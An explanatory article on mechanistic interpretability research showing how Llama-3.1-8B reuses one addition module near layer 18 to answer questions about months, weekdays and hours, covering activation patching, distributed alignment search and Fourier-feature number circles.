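# Shared Modules in Neural Networks: How One Component Can Process Many Kinds of Input

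## What would it mean for a network to share one module across many kinds of input?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers, its parameters, which a training process adjusts until the program performs well. Nobody writes down the steps a trained network follows to reach an answer, and they are not obvious from its parameters. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover these steps from the network's internals.

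A language model can add two numbers, name the weekday three days after Friday, and work out what time it will be nine hours from now. All of these tasks involve addition. The network might use separate machinery for each, or it might use a shared module, which is one component that performs the same operation on different kinds of input. A component that adds numbers cannot work directly on the word "Friday", so to share it, the network must first convert the different inputs into a common format, an internal representation that the module can work on.

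The fullest case so far is Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from the company Meta with about eight billion parameters. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, concluded that it answers the question "What month is six months after August?" in three steps:

1. It converts August into the number 8.
2. It adds 8 and 6 to get 14.
3. It converts 14 into February.

The number 14 is the sum before the model reduces it to a place in the twelve-month cycle, so it doesn't correspond to any month.

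A network could instead have a separate circuit for each kind of quantity and give the same answer. A circuit is the set of components responsible for a network's behaviour on a task. The months circuit might arrange the twelve months in a ring and move six places on from August to February, without computing 14 as an intermediate step. A weekdays circuit might do the same on a ring of seven. Feucht and colleagues treated this as the natural hypothesis to test because language models represent months and weekdays in circles, and small networks trained on addition that wraps around compute with periodic representations.

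The other rival explanation is that the network has memorised a table of answers. It would link "six months after August" to "February" as it links "the capital of France" to "Paris", without doing any arithmetic. Such a table need not be large. Feucht and colleagues tested 288 questions about months (twelve months, each with offsets from one to twenty-four), 98 about weekdays, 1,152 about hours and 10,000 plain sums.

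### Inside a transformer

Llama is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token's position a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B the list has 4,096 entries. This vector is the residual stream, and 32 layers work on it in turn. Each layer has two parts, an attention block and then a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, also known as a feed-forward block. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update from it and adds the update back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream leaving layer ℓ as

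$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

leaving out some rescaling. So the stream at any layer equals the token's starting vector plus every update so far. Because the updates simply add up, a researcher can ask what one component contributed, and can take that contribution away.

An attention block consists of several heads. At each position a head computes a query, and it compares the query with a key from every position it can draw on. The better the match, the more of that position's information the head adds to the stream where it is working. Heads therefore move information between positions. An MLP works on one position at a time. In its basic form it computes

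$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2,$$

where σ is a simple nonlinear function. One row of $W_1$ and the matching column of $W_2$ make up one MLP neuron. The row is the direction that the neuron reads in the stream, σ turns the reading into a strength, and the column is the direction that the neuron writes, scaled by that strength. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) puts the division of labour in similar terms, with heads as routers across positions and MLP layers as the place where processing within a position happens.

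This constrains how a transformer can answer the months question. "Six" and "August" sit at different positions, and the model predicts its next token from the last position in the text. An MLP at that last position cannot add 6 and 8 until attention heads have moved both there. The layers also run in order, so a result from layer 20 is available only to later layers.

A shared module has to do the same job for each kind of input, which makes the activity of individual neurons ambiguous evidence of sharing. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several concepts with no apparent connection. One common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so features have to overlap. A neuron that is active on both months and weekdays could thus be doing two unrelated jobs.

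### Probes, ablation and patching

A probe is a simple model that researchers train to read a quantity off a network's internal activations. For example, a probe might name the month in a question from the residual stream at the last position. Ablation removes a component's contribution, often by setting it to zero. Researchers might ablate a neuron and count how many months questions the network still gets right. Patching copies activations from one run of the network into another. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of copying activations from "the capital of Italy is" into "the capital of France is" to see whether the output changes from Paris to Rome. The paper adds that this patch reveals only the components behind the difference between the two prompts, so it misses whatever makes the answer a city in both cases.

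With well-chosen prompts, a patch can also identify what kind of information a part of the network holds. For example, a researcher might copy activations from the prompt "five months after March", whose answer is August, into "two months after September", whose answer is November. If the copied activations carry the starting month, the output should become May, two months after March. If they carry the offset, it should become February, five months after September. If they carry the final answer, it should become August. Researchers often report the share of such trials that match the prediction, called interchange intervention accuracy.

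Probes cannot do this, because they detect information that the network may never use. A probe can also score well by memorising which words go with which labels. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual safeguard, a control task with random labels, which shows how much a probe can achieve by memorising. The paper also describes an early way to test whether a network uses the information. Elazar and colleagues found a direction with a probe, removed it from the representation and measured how far the model's performance fell.

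In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) compare what probes can read from a network with what the network uses. They trained a twelve-layer image transformer to count black shapes, from one to ten, until it made no mistakes. In the final layers, probes could read the total count from the activations at individual shapes' positions with over 90% accuracy, but patching those activations did not change the output. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, but copying the activation of one shape from a two-shape image onto the same shape in an image where it stood alone changed the answer from one to two. The pattern held on 20 pairs of images. This is one small network on an artificial task, but it is enough to show that a network doesn't necessarily use the information a probe can read from it.

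*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones in a language model, and split the probe's direction into finer features. Ablating features chosen partly for their activation strength flipped the model's behaviour 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as ablating the features most closely aligned with the probe.

Interventions can mislead too. Patching may fail because later layers overwrite the copied information. Huang and Chang tentatively use this to explain another of their results, in which the position that delivers the network's final answer held a readable count by the middle layers, but patching it had an effect only in the last ones. An ablation can leave performance intact because other components compensate, which researchers call the hydra effect. Sharkey and colleagues also warn that a network with activations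 altered by hand may behave in ways it never would on ordinary text. An intervention that produces a specific, predicted change is therefore much better evidence than one that changes nothing.

### How to tell sharing from its rivals

The three designs lead to different expectations in four kinds of experiment.

| Experiment | One shared adder | A circuit for each kind | A memorised table |
|---|---|---|---|
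| Locate where the two inputs combine | Same place in every task | Own place for each task | No step that combines quantities |
| Patch from "6+8=" into a months question | February | No predictable month | No predictable month |
| Ablate the component found on one task | All the tasks suffer | That task suffers | Only the answers held there suffer |
| Compare wrong answers | Tasks fail in similar ways | Each task fails in its own way | Failures follow what training covered |

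The experiments differ in how strongly they support a shared module. Finding that the tasks are computed in the same layer is fairly weak evidence, because the network can't answer any of these questions until attention heads have brought both inputs to the last position, so separate circuits could easily end up in the same layer. Ablation is weak evidence unless unrelated abilities survive, because removing something the network needs for nearly any question would also harm every task in the table. Similar errors may come from the conversions before and after the adder. In Llama, the questions about months, weekdays and hours do fail in similar ways, mostly when the answer wraps past the end of the cycle, but Feucht and colleagues found that on many of the months questions the model had computed the sum correctly and then made a mistake converting it back into a month.

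Patching activations between tasks is the hardest test to pass by accident, because both tasks must store a value in the same place and encode it the same way. An activation that represents 14 in a sum must also represent 14 in a question about months. The test also works in the other direction: if we copy the result of "six months after August" (8 + 6) into an unrelated sum, a model with a shared adder should print 14. A months circuit that counts in a cycle of twelve could not represent 14. It would give the same result, March, for "two months after January" and "fourteen months after January", whereas an adder would give 3 and 15.

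Copying the whole residual stream vector at the last position could make the model answer a question about months with a number, because the vector holds information about the kind of answer expected as well as the sum. Researchers therefore try to copy only a subspace, a small set of directions that carries the sum and little else.

### Why a network might share, and why it might not

The usual argument for sharing a module is that it saves parameters. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain account of the company's own Llama work, explains that training has a finite number of parameters to use for new abilities, which favours reuse across related tasks.

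Saving parameters is a weak reason to build an adder for months alone. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025) starts from an earlier estimate that transformers can memorise about two bits per parameter. One month out of twelve takes about 3.6 bits, so all 288 answers would fit in roughly 500 parameters, a negligible share of a model with eight billion. Memorising plain addition takes far more space, because the table grows with the square of the largest number. All pairs of numbers up to 10,000 would take up around 700 million parameters, nearly a tenth of the model. So the pressure to build an adder probably comes from ordinary arithmetic. Once the adder exists, the model can answer questions about months by converting them into the adder's input format and converting the result back.

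The way networks learn may also favour sharing. *The Neural Race Reduction* (2022) analyses simplified networks in which several pathways could each solve a task, and finds that the pathway shared by the most tasks comes to dominate. Because it learns from the examples of all those tasks, it reduces the error first and leaves little for the other pathways to correct. The networks had to start with small weights, and sharing dominated reliably only when training covered roughly 40% of the possible combinations of input and output. Networks with larger starting weights did just as well on the combinations they had seen but failed on new ones.

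Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), however, found that several standard kinds of network failed to reuse their parts. Their method, described in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, identifies which weights a particular function depends on.

In transformers, the one-way order of the layers is another obstacle to sharing. Johnston and colleagues illustrate it with questions such as "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" With a set N of people and a set R of relationships, memorising every answer separately takes about |N||R|² log|N| bits. A single lookup function, applied first to Bob and then to Bob's mother, takes only |N||R| log|N| bits, which is |R| times fewer. But the network finds Bob's mother only after passing the layers that did the lookup, so it can't use them again. The natural solution is a second copy of the same facts in later layers, which takes twice as many bits as one function.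 When Johnston and colleagues trained small transformers on made-up people, both the amount the models could store and the new questions they could answer fitted two copies better than either one function or a full table.

The months question needs only one addition, so this obstacle doesn't come up. It would for a question that needs two, such as "What month is three months after the month that is six months after August?", because an adder confined to one layer would have to work twice in a single pass. A model can avoid the problem by writing out the intermediate answer, since every new token starts another pass through all the layers. In the experiments on made-up people, the models that wrote out the first answer appeared to learn each fact only once.

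## How does Llama-3.1-8B answer "What month is six months after August?"

Feucht and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B plain addition problems and three cyclic tasks, which are questions about quantities that wrap around (months, weekdays and hours). The offset, or number to add, went up to two full cycles.

| Task | Example prompt | Correct overall | Offsets within one cycle | Offsets in the second cycle |
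|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | What month is six months after August? | 65.3% | 81.9% | 48.6% |
| Weekdays | What day is three days after Friday? | 71.4% | 91.8% | 51.0% |
| Hours | In 24-hour time, it is now 13:00. What time will it be in four hours? | 70.8% | 97.0% | 44.6% |
| Addition | 6+8= | 97.2% | – | – |

Llama adds well, and it is fairly reliable on cyclic questions when the offset is within one cycle. Beyond that, it gets about half right. Its accuracy also depends heavily on wording. With offsets of up to twelve months, it correctly answered 51% of questions about the month of a birthday and 19% of those about a pregnant woman's due date.

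### The proposed algorithm

Feucht and colleagues wrote their hypothesis as a small program with named variables. The question supplies the offset $N$ and a starting concept $C_{\text{in}}$, such as August. The program looks up the concept number $K$, which is 8 for August, and the base $B$, which is 12 for months, 7 for weekdays and 24 for hours. Then it computes a sum $S$ and an output $C_{\text{out}}$:

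$$K = \text{number}(C_{\text{in}}), \qquad S = N + K, \qquad C_{\text{out}} = \text{concept}(S \bmod B).$$

For six months after August, $S$ is 14. Dividing 14 by 12 leaves a remainder of 2, and the second month is February. A remainder of 0 stands for December. In plain addition, the concept number of 8 is 8 and the base is infinite, so the program prints the sum unchanged. The published version also has an output number between the sum and the answer, which only copies the sum.

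All four tasks involve the same sum before wrapping, $S = N + K$. This sum is the variable to look for inside the network.

The program could give the same answers as Llama but compute them differently. The test is to change one variable in the program and the matching part of the network, then check whether the two still give the same answer. If they do for every pair of prompts, the program is a causal abstraction of the network. In practice they agree on some share of the pairs, and that share is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

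### Where the two inputs meet

To find the matching parts, Feucht and colleagues first copied whole residual stream vectors between prompts. On the weekdays task, the offset reaches the last position at layer 15. Copying the vector there from "two days after Monday" into "five days after Thursday" made the model answer Saturday, two days after Thursday, 81% of the time. After about layer 18, copying the vector at the last position transferred the source prompt's answer instead.

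The starting day was harder to locate. Copying the vector at the day's own position changed the answer only up to layers 15 to 17, which suggests that attention then moves the day to the last position. But the vector there already contains the offset by that point, so copying it transfers both. Transferring only the day requires knowing which directions in the vector represent it.

Distributed alignment search finds such directions by training. The method comes from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which replaced an earlier brute-force search with gradient descent, the same kind of step-by-step adjustment that trains neural networks. It works on one variable at a time:

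1. Take two prompts, an original and a counterfactual, and use the program to work out what the original's answer would be if the chosen variable had its value from the counterfactual.
2. Run the network on both prompts and store the residual stream vector of each at the layer and position of interest. Call them $h_o$ and $h_c$.
3. Replace the part of $h_o$ that lies in a small subspace with the matching part of $h_c$, and let the network finish its run on the original prompt.
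4. Adjust the subspace so that the network gives the program's answer with higher probability. The network's own parameters stay fixed.

A matrix $R$ with $k$ columns describes the subspace. The columns have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and in Llama-3.1-8B each has 4,096 entries. The third step is then

$$h = h_o + R\,(R^{\top}h_c - R^{\top}h_o).$$

The product $R^{\top}h$ gives the $k$ coordinates of a vector $h$ inside the subspace. The formula subtracts the original's coordinates and adds the counterfactual's, leaving the other $4{,}096 - k$ dimensions unchanged.

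As with whole-vector patches, the model's new answer shows whether the subspace holds the starting value, the offset or the whole answer.

Feucht and colleagues ran the search separately for each task and variable, at every layer, before and after the MLP. For each task, they drew 4,096 pairs from prompts that Llama answers correctly, so the results describe how the model works when it succeeds. They trained on 3,584 pairs and tested on the other 512. They tried subspaces of up to eight dimensions, and up to sixteen for hours and addition, where eight gave weaker results. The best subspaces at layer 18 scored as follows on the test pairs.

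| Task | Starting value, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

In the cyclic tasks, patching can change either input separately just before the layer-18 MLP, but it mostly fails just after. For the starting month, patching accuracy falls by about 80 points. Patching the answer starts to work at the same point. This is what one would expect if the MLP takes in the two inputs and writes out their combination. The inputs are probably still in the residual stream, since an MLP only adds to it, but the later layers seem to rely on the result.

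Plain addition fits this picture less well. Its answer is easy to patch after the MLP, but patching the two input numbers is only about 62% and 64% accurate. Feucht and colleagues describe the inputs of a sum as more "fused" than those of a cyclic question, where the month and the offset are different kinds of thing and seem to occupy fairly separate directions. The evidence for a common format is therefore stronger for layer 18's output than for its input.

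They also compared the subspaces of different tasks directly, using the angles between them to score their overlap. A score of 0 means that two subspaces are perpendicular, and 1 means that they coincide or that one contains the other. The answer subspaces overlapped most around layers 16 to 20, far more than random subspaces did. The input subspaces also overlapped.

However, a patch's accuracy within one task isn't enough to determine what information the patch carries. The search on the months task favors subspaces that make the model name the right month. A subspace that holds 14 does this, because later layers turn 14 into February, and so does a subspace that holds February. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* describes a similar ambiguity. It found subspaces that perfectly matched a variable for lexical entailment (whether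 one word implies another, as "dog" implies "animal"), but these could be broken down further into parts that encoded the identity of each word.

### Moving a sum between tasks

Patching between tasks can distinguish a representation of 14 (8 + 6) from one of February. Feucht and colleagues combined the answer subspaces for addition and a cyclic task into one larger subspace, then copied its contents from one task to the other.

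The researchers first patched activations from addition into the cyclic tasks. When they copied the activations for "6+8=" into a months prompt, the model tended to answer February, whatever the prompt had asked. This worked best at layer 18. Accuracy on months was about the same with patching as without it, and all three cyclic tasks reached at least 40%, where guessing would give 14% for weekdays, 8% for months and 4% for hours. For weekdays, the prediction held only with an unusual numbering in which Monday is 5. The model answered with a month, not the number 14, so the patch supplied a quantity and the prompt still determined the kind of answer.

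As the sums grew, the patched model failed more often, and its failures closely matched those it makes on ordinary months questions. This is what should happen if sums from addition and sums from months questions go through the same conversion.

Patching in this direction shows that the later layers can turn a number into a month, but Llama might still answer ordinary months questions some other way. Patching in the opposite direction mostly settles this, because it shows what the model has computed during a months question. When Feucht and colleagues copied the activations for "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, the model tended to print 14. Across the months prompts, the model gave the predicted sum in more than 60% of cases, and the patch never raised the probability of any month. Two questions with the same answer produced different numbers if their sums differed. For example,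 questions with sums of 9 and 21 both have the answer September, but after patching they gave 9 and 21, respectively.

The figure of 60% includes some answers that are too high by 100. Patching "six months after August" raised the probability of 114 as well as 14, and 114 was sometimes the most likely answer. The same happened with weekdays and hours. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model never needs to represent the hundreds place in these tasks, since a months question in their set can't produce a sum above 36. The patch would then determine only the last two digits. This is plausible, though they didn't test it directly. These errors also fit the idea that the shared component works in base 10, using features that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, among other periods.

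Hours show the order of the steps most clearly, because an hour is already a number. Patching from hours into addition worked well at layer 18 and at layer 16, before the addition happens. Feucht and colleagues take this to mean that the hours inputs are in a form addition can use, perhaps because the prompt contains ordinary number tokens. At late layers, the patch produced the wrapped hour instead of the sum. For 20:00 plus seven hours, patching would give 27 at the middle layers and 3 at late layers.

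A separate months circuit or a table of answers would not easily explain the results in both directions. But even counting the echoes, up to four in ten patches from months into addition gave some other number, so the match between the program and the network is far from complete.

### Turning 14 into February

Most of Llama's mistakes on months come after the addition. In the full set of 288 month questions, 66 have a sum of 12 or less and need no wrapping, and the model answers all of them correctly. It answers 55% of the other 222 correctly, and its accuracy falls as the sum goes further past 12.

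| Sum before wrapping | Months | Weekdays | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to one cycle | 100% | 95.2% | 100% |
| Between one and two cycles | 68.1% | 87.8% | 81.1% |
| Between two and three cycles | 30.8% | 25.0% | 17.8% |

Feucht and colleagues used patching to study months questions that Llama gets wrong, such as "twenty months after October", where the sum is 30 and the answer is June. When they patched from these questions into addition problems, the model output the correct sum in 63% of interventions.

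The proposed program does this step by taking a remainder, but Llama is poor at taking remainders when asked directly. Feucht and colleagues gave it 1,000 questions of the form "What is (a + b) mod k?", and accuracy was low for most values of k, including 7, 12 and 24. Even when they limited the sums to the range that appears in the cyclic tasks, the model did better on the questions about months, weekdays and hours than on the same arithmetic in explicit form.

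The conversion therefore seems unlikely to use a general operation for remainders. A simpler possibility is that the later layers have learned separate links, such as 13 to January and 14 to February. Only 36 such links would cover every sum in the months task, and a model probably gets more practice with 14 than with 33 from text, which would explain why accuracy falls as the sum rises. But at high sums, the wrong answers tend to stay a fixed distance from the right month as the sum increases, which is more orderly than one would expect from unrelated links. Feucht and colleagues did not analyse how the conversion works and leave it for future work.

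They conclude from the wrap-around errors that Llama must treat January as a starting point. If it answered by moving around a circle of months, "four months after January" and "four months after November" should be equally easy, but the second is much harder.

This argument depends partly on how the question is worded. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, tested the same model on offsets up to twelve with prompts such as "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is". They compared only the scores of the twelve months and took the highest as the answer. Llama-3.1-8B got 95% of the 144 prompts right, compared with 82% in Feucht and colleagues' version. Of these prompts, 78 wrap past December. The model gets about two thirds of those right with Feucht and colleagues' wording. With Haim and McNamee's, it must get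 about nine in ten right, even if all its errors are on prompts that wrap. So a different prompt and more lenient scoring remove much of the trouble with wrapping, at least within the first cycle. The patches that keep 9 and 21 apart are better evidence against a ring than the errors are.

Haim and McNamee also give some indication of when the conversion happens. They pushed the model from one month towards another by adding the difference between two average vectors. This was effective at the position of the starting month in roughly the first two thirds of the layers. At the last position, using averages over prompts that lead to the same answer, it was effective in roughly the last third. They found the same two phases for weekdays and clock times, and in Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

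The late start of the second phase makes sense if layer 18 holds a sum. Some prompts whose answer is February have a sum of 2 and others have a sum of 14, so averaging them at layer 18 would blend two different numbers and would not point clearly to February. After the conversion, both kinds of prompt would look alike. This is an inference from the two sets of results, and neither group tested it.

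### Do the months lie on a circle?

Two years earlier, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) had given a seemingly different account in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They found that language models arrange the months in a circle, in calendar order, and the weekdays in another. They first found these circles in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and Mistral 7B, using an automatic method that was not designed to find months or weekdays specifically. They then tested whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the predecessor of Llama-3.1-8B, use the circles to answer questions.

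For this they trained a probe that maps the activations at the month's position onto a circle, with month $\alpha$ at the point

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi\alpha}{12},\ \sin\frac{2\pi\alpha}{12}\right).$$

To change the month, they moved the activation to a different month's point on the circle. They also replaced everything else in the vector with its average over all the prompts, which removed any information about the original month from outside the circle. In the early layers, this changed the model's answer almost as much as replacing the entire vector did. The same was true for the weekdays circle. In Mistral, they also tried points across the plane, inside and outside the circle, and concluded that the model uses the angle to determine the day.

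So the models do use these circles, but how they get from there to the answer is less clear. Engels and colleagues also looked for the answer in the activations at the last position. It did not appear in the directions along which the activations vary most, but when they subtracted everything that the starting day and the offset could explain separately, a clear circle of answers appeared in layer 25 of Mistral. They suggested that the model might use trigonometry, rotating the starting day's angle by an amount that depends on the offset. Small networks trained only on addition that wraps around do something like this.

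Feucht and colleagues repeated the search for circles in Llama-3.1-8B. At the position of the month, weekday or hour in the question, they found a circle throughout the layers. At the last position, they could not reliably find a circle of answers until layers 22 to 25. If the model found its answer by rotating a point around a circle of months, that circle should be present at layer 18, where the two inputs combine. They concluded that the calculation does not rely on such a circle.

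Not finding a circle at layer 18 is only limited evidence that there isn't one. Feucht and colleagues searched the five directions along which the activations vary most. Engels and colleagues first used the same method, but found that in Mistral the starting day and the offset can hide the circle of answers from this kind of search. A circle at layer 18 of Llama could be hidden in the same way. Stronger evidence against a circle is that the activations at layer 18 distinguish 9 from 21, which would have the same position on a circle of twelve.

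The experiments on the input circle are consistent with either account. Moving the activation from August to October on the circle changes the starting month, so any method that starts from the month will give a different answer. Llama could read August from the circle, convert it to 8, add 6, and turn the sum back into a month, with the answer circle appearing after that. Engels and colleagues' results for Llama 3 8B fit this timing reasonably well. They found that the answer appears at about layers 20 to 25, close to where Feucht and colleagues see the answer circle emerge in Llama-3.1-8B.

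Ten layers after the addition, the model's choice of answer does depend on a position on the circle of answers. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), a group that overlaps with Feucht and colleagues, tested this at layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They averaged the activations of all the questions with the same answer and drew a smooth curve through the averages. When they replaced the model's activation with points along this curve, for example from Monday to Thursday, the model's answers passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. When they moved in a straight line between the same two points, the answer jumped between days that are not neighbours.

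### Why the circles are there

Llama has a circle of months even if it doesn't calculate with it. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, attribute the circle to the way people write about months. How often two months appear near each other in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. For example, January and March appear together about as often as June and August, relative to how common each word is.

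Their proof is for word embeddings, a simpler technique than language models that gives each word one vector based only on which words occur near it. They start from a table with a row and a column for each month, where each entry measures how much more often the two months occur together than chance would predict. If the entry depends only on the distance between the months, each row is the row above shifted by one place. Tables of this kind have a well-known property: waves describe their main patterns. The vector that the method learns for month $i$ is then, up to an overall scale,

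$$\left(\sqrt{\lambda_1}\cos\tfrac{2\pi i}{12},\ \sqrt{\lambda_1}\sin\tfrac{2\pi i}{12},\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\cos\tfrac{4\pi i}{12},\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\sin\tfrac{4\pi i}{12},\ \dots\right).$$

Each $\lambda$ measures the strength of one wave in the table. Nearby months occur together more often than distant ones, so the slowest wave, which completes one turn a year, is the strongest. The first two coordinates place the months on a circle, and the faster waves add smaller ripples.

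Karkada and colleagues checked the prediction on the internal activations of Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google, and on word embeddings that they trained on English Wikipedia. Both showed the predicted circle. When they removed the information about which months occur together, the Wikipedia embeddings still put the months in a circle in the right order, because other words also carry information about the season. "Ski" appears more often near "December", for example, and "beach" near "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The theory covers only word embeddings, so the evidence for language models is the match with Gemma's activations.

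On this explanation, a model would form the circle by learning which words go together, without having to work out what month comes six months after August. GPT-2 has circles of months and weekdays, but Engels and colleagues found that it answered only 10 of 144 month questions correctly, fewer than the 12 or so expected from guessing. A circle in a model's activations is therefore poor evidence that the model uses it to calculate.

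There is also some doubt about how continuous the circle is. Engels and colleagues found that Mistral places "very early on Monday" slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, which suggests that positions between the days mean something. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) re-examined the weekday circle by moving activations around it in the early layers. The model's behaviour barely changed near each of the seven days and changed quickly in between, more like a switch with seven settings. This would suit a model that only needs to identify the day and convert it to a number. The result differs from the smooth movement that Wurgaft and colleagues saw at layer 28, but their experiment looked at the end of the process rather than the start.

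More recently, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) also studied the intermediate numbers in Llama-3.1-8B. It fine-tuned several copies of the model with LoRA, a low-compute method that adds small corrections to the existing parameters, then measured how closely the activations follow ideal number circles with periods from 2 to 100. At layer 18, fine-tuning sharpened number circles that the original model already had.

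For Llama-3.1-8B, the two accounts are mostly compatible, but Engels and colleagues' suggestion about trigonometry on the circle of answers conflicts with the patching results. They offered it only as a possibility, and their clearest evidence for it came from weekdays in Mistral 7B. Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama-3.1-8B and caution against assuming that other models work the same way, so Mistral may still calculate on the circle. Patching between weekdays and addition in Mistral would test this directly.

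## How does the shared module add two numbers?

Patching between tasks shows that Llama-3.1-8B computes the sum around the MLP of layer 18, but not how the MLP adds. That depends on how the residual stream encodes numbers. Llama places each number on several circles at once, rather than along a line, and the module adds two numbers by adding their angles on each circle.

### Numbers as angles

A Fourier feature is a pair of directions in the residual stream that encodes a number as an angle. Its period $T$ is how many numbers fit into a full turn, so the number $n$ sits at

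$$\theta_T(n) = \frac{n}{T}\times 360^\circ.$$

With a period of 10, each step is 36 degrees, and 4, 14 and 24 all land on the same point. This circle therefore records the remainder after division by 10, which is the last digit. Feucht and colleagues worked with circles of periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. To add 6 and 8, the module has to add their angles on each circle:

| Period | Angle of 6 | Angle of 8 | Angle of the sum | Remainder |
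|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0 |
| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° | 4 |
| 10 | 216° | 288° | 504°, or 144° | 4 |
| 20 | 108° | 144° | 252° | 14 |
| 50 | 43.2° | 57.6° | 100.8° | 14 |
| 100 | 21.6° | 28.8° | 50.4° | 14 |

On the circle of period 10, the two angles add up to a full turn plus 144 degrees, which is the angle for 4. The module can add on each circle separately, without carrying from one digit to the next.

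Together, the remainders identify the sum. In the months task, sums run from 2 to 36. For example, a remainder of 0 on period 2 leaves the even numbers, and a remainder of 4 on period 5 narrows these to 4, 14, 24 and 34. Period 10 doesn't narrow them further, because periods 2 and 5 already determine the last digit. A remainder of 14 on period 20 leaves 14 and 34, and a remainder of 14 on period 50 leaves only 14.

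All six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same angle on every circle. This would explain why patching "six months after August" into a sum sometimes made the model print 114.

The circle of period 100 could identify every number below 100 by itself. Goodfire calls the reason for the smaller circles "something of an open question", but thinks it is precision. On the largest circle, 14 and 15 are only 3.6 degrees apart, while on the circle of period 2 they are on opposite sides.

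The difference is easy to see if we give each candidate answer $m$ a score for how close it is to 14 on all the circles:

$$\text{score}(m) = \sum_T \cos\!\big(\theta_T(14) - \theta_T(m)\big).$$

With the largest circle alone, 14 scores 1 and 15 scores 0.998, so a little noise could swap them. With all six circles, 14 scores 6, and the next-highest score among the possible months sums is 3.5, for 34. Llama's later layers may not weight the circles equally, but any readout of this kind works better with both large and small circles.

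### How a neuron can add two angles

An MLP doesn't receive angles directly. For a number at angle $x$, it can read the coordinates $\cos x$ and $\sin x$. The coordinates of the sum come from the standard identities

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y,$$
$$\sin(x+y) = \sin x\cos y + \cos x\sin y.$$

The network therefore has to multiply a reading of one input by a reading of the other.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where totals wrap around after 112. The network learned to do this by placing its inputs on circles at five main frequencies, which its MLP combined into the sine and cosine of the sum. The network then scored each candidate answer by adding up cosines, much like the score above. Of its 512 neurons, 433 worked mainly with a single frequency.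 When the researchers kept only the part of these neurons' activity that depended on the sum, the network's loss, a measure of its error, fell by 77%, which suggests that the rest of their activity was noise.

That network had ordinary neurons, which can multiply only indirectly, through the curve of their activation function. Llama has a gated MLP, in which multiplication is built in:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h)\odot W_{\text{up}}h\big)\,W_{\text{down}}.$$

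Each neuron takes two readings of the residual stream, applies SiLU to the first, multiplies the result by the second, and writes the product along its own direction. The symbol ⊙ stands for this neuron-by-neuron multiplication. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones close to zero, so the first reading acts as a gate on the second.

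Suppose that the gate reads $\cos x$ from one input and the other side, called the up side, reads $\cos y$ from the other input. Leaving SiLU aside for now, the neuron computes their product. To rewrite the product, take the identity for $\cos(x+y)$ above and its counterpart for the difference:

$$\cos(x-y) = \cos x\cos y + \sin x\sin y.$$

Adding the two cancels the sines, and halving the result gives

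$$\cos x\cos y = \tfrac12\big[\cos(x+y) + \cos(x-y)\big].$$

So a single neuron gives half of what the module needs, plus an unwanted term that depends on the difference between the inputs. A second neuron can remove it. If the second neuron reads $\sin x$ and $\sin y$, its product is $\tfrac12[\cos(x-y) - \cos(x+y)]$. If it writes in the opposite direction to the first neuron, the unwanted terms cancel and the useful ones add up to $\cos(x+y)$. Two more neurons do the same for the sine. Here are all four for 6 + 8 on the circle of period 10, where $x$ is 216 degrees and $y$ is 288 degrees:

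| Gate reads | Up side reads | Effect on the cosine coordinate | Effect on the sine coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| cos x | cos y | −0.25 | – |
| sin x | sin y | −0.56 | – |
| sin x | cos y | – | −0.18 |
| cos x | sin y | – | +0.77 |
| Total | | −0.81 | +0.59 |

The point (−0.81, 0.59) is at 144 degrees, the position of 4.

In general, a neuron whose gate responds most strongly at angle $\varphi$ and whose up side responds most strongly at $\psi$ should write towards $\varphi + \psi$. The unwanted terms cancel if the phases in a group of neurons are spread evenly enough, so the neurons don't need to be at right angles to each other.

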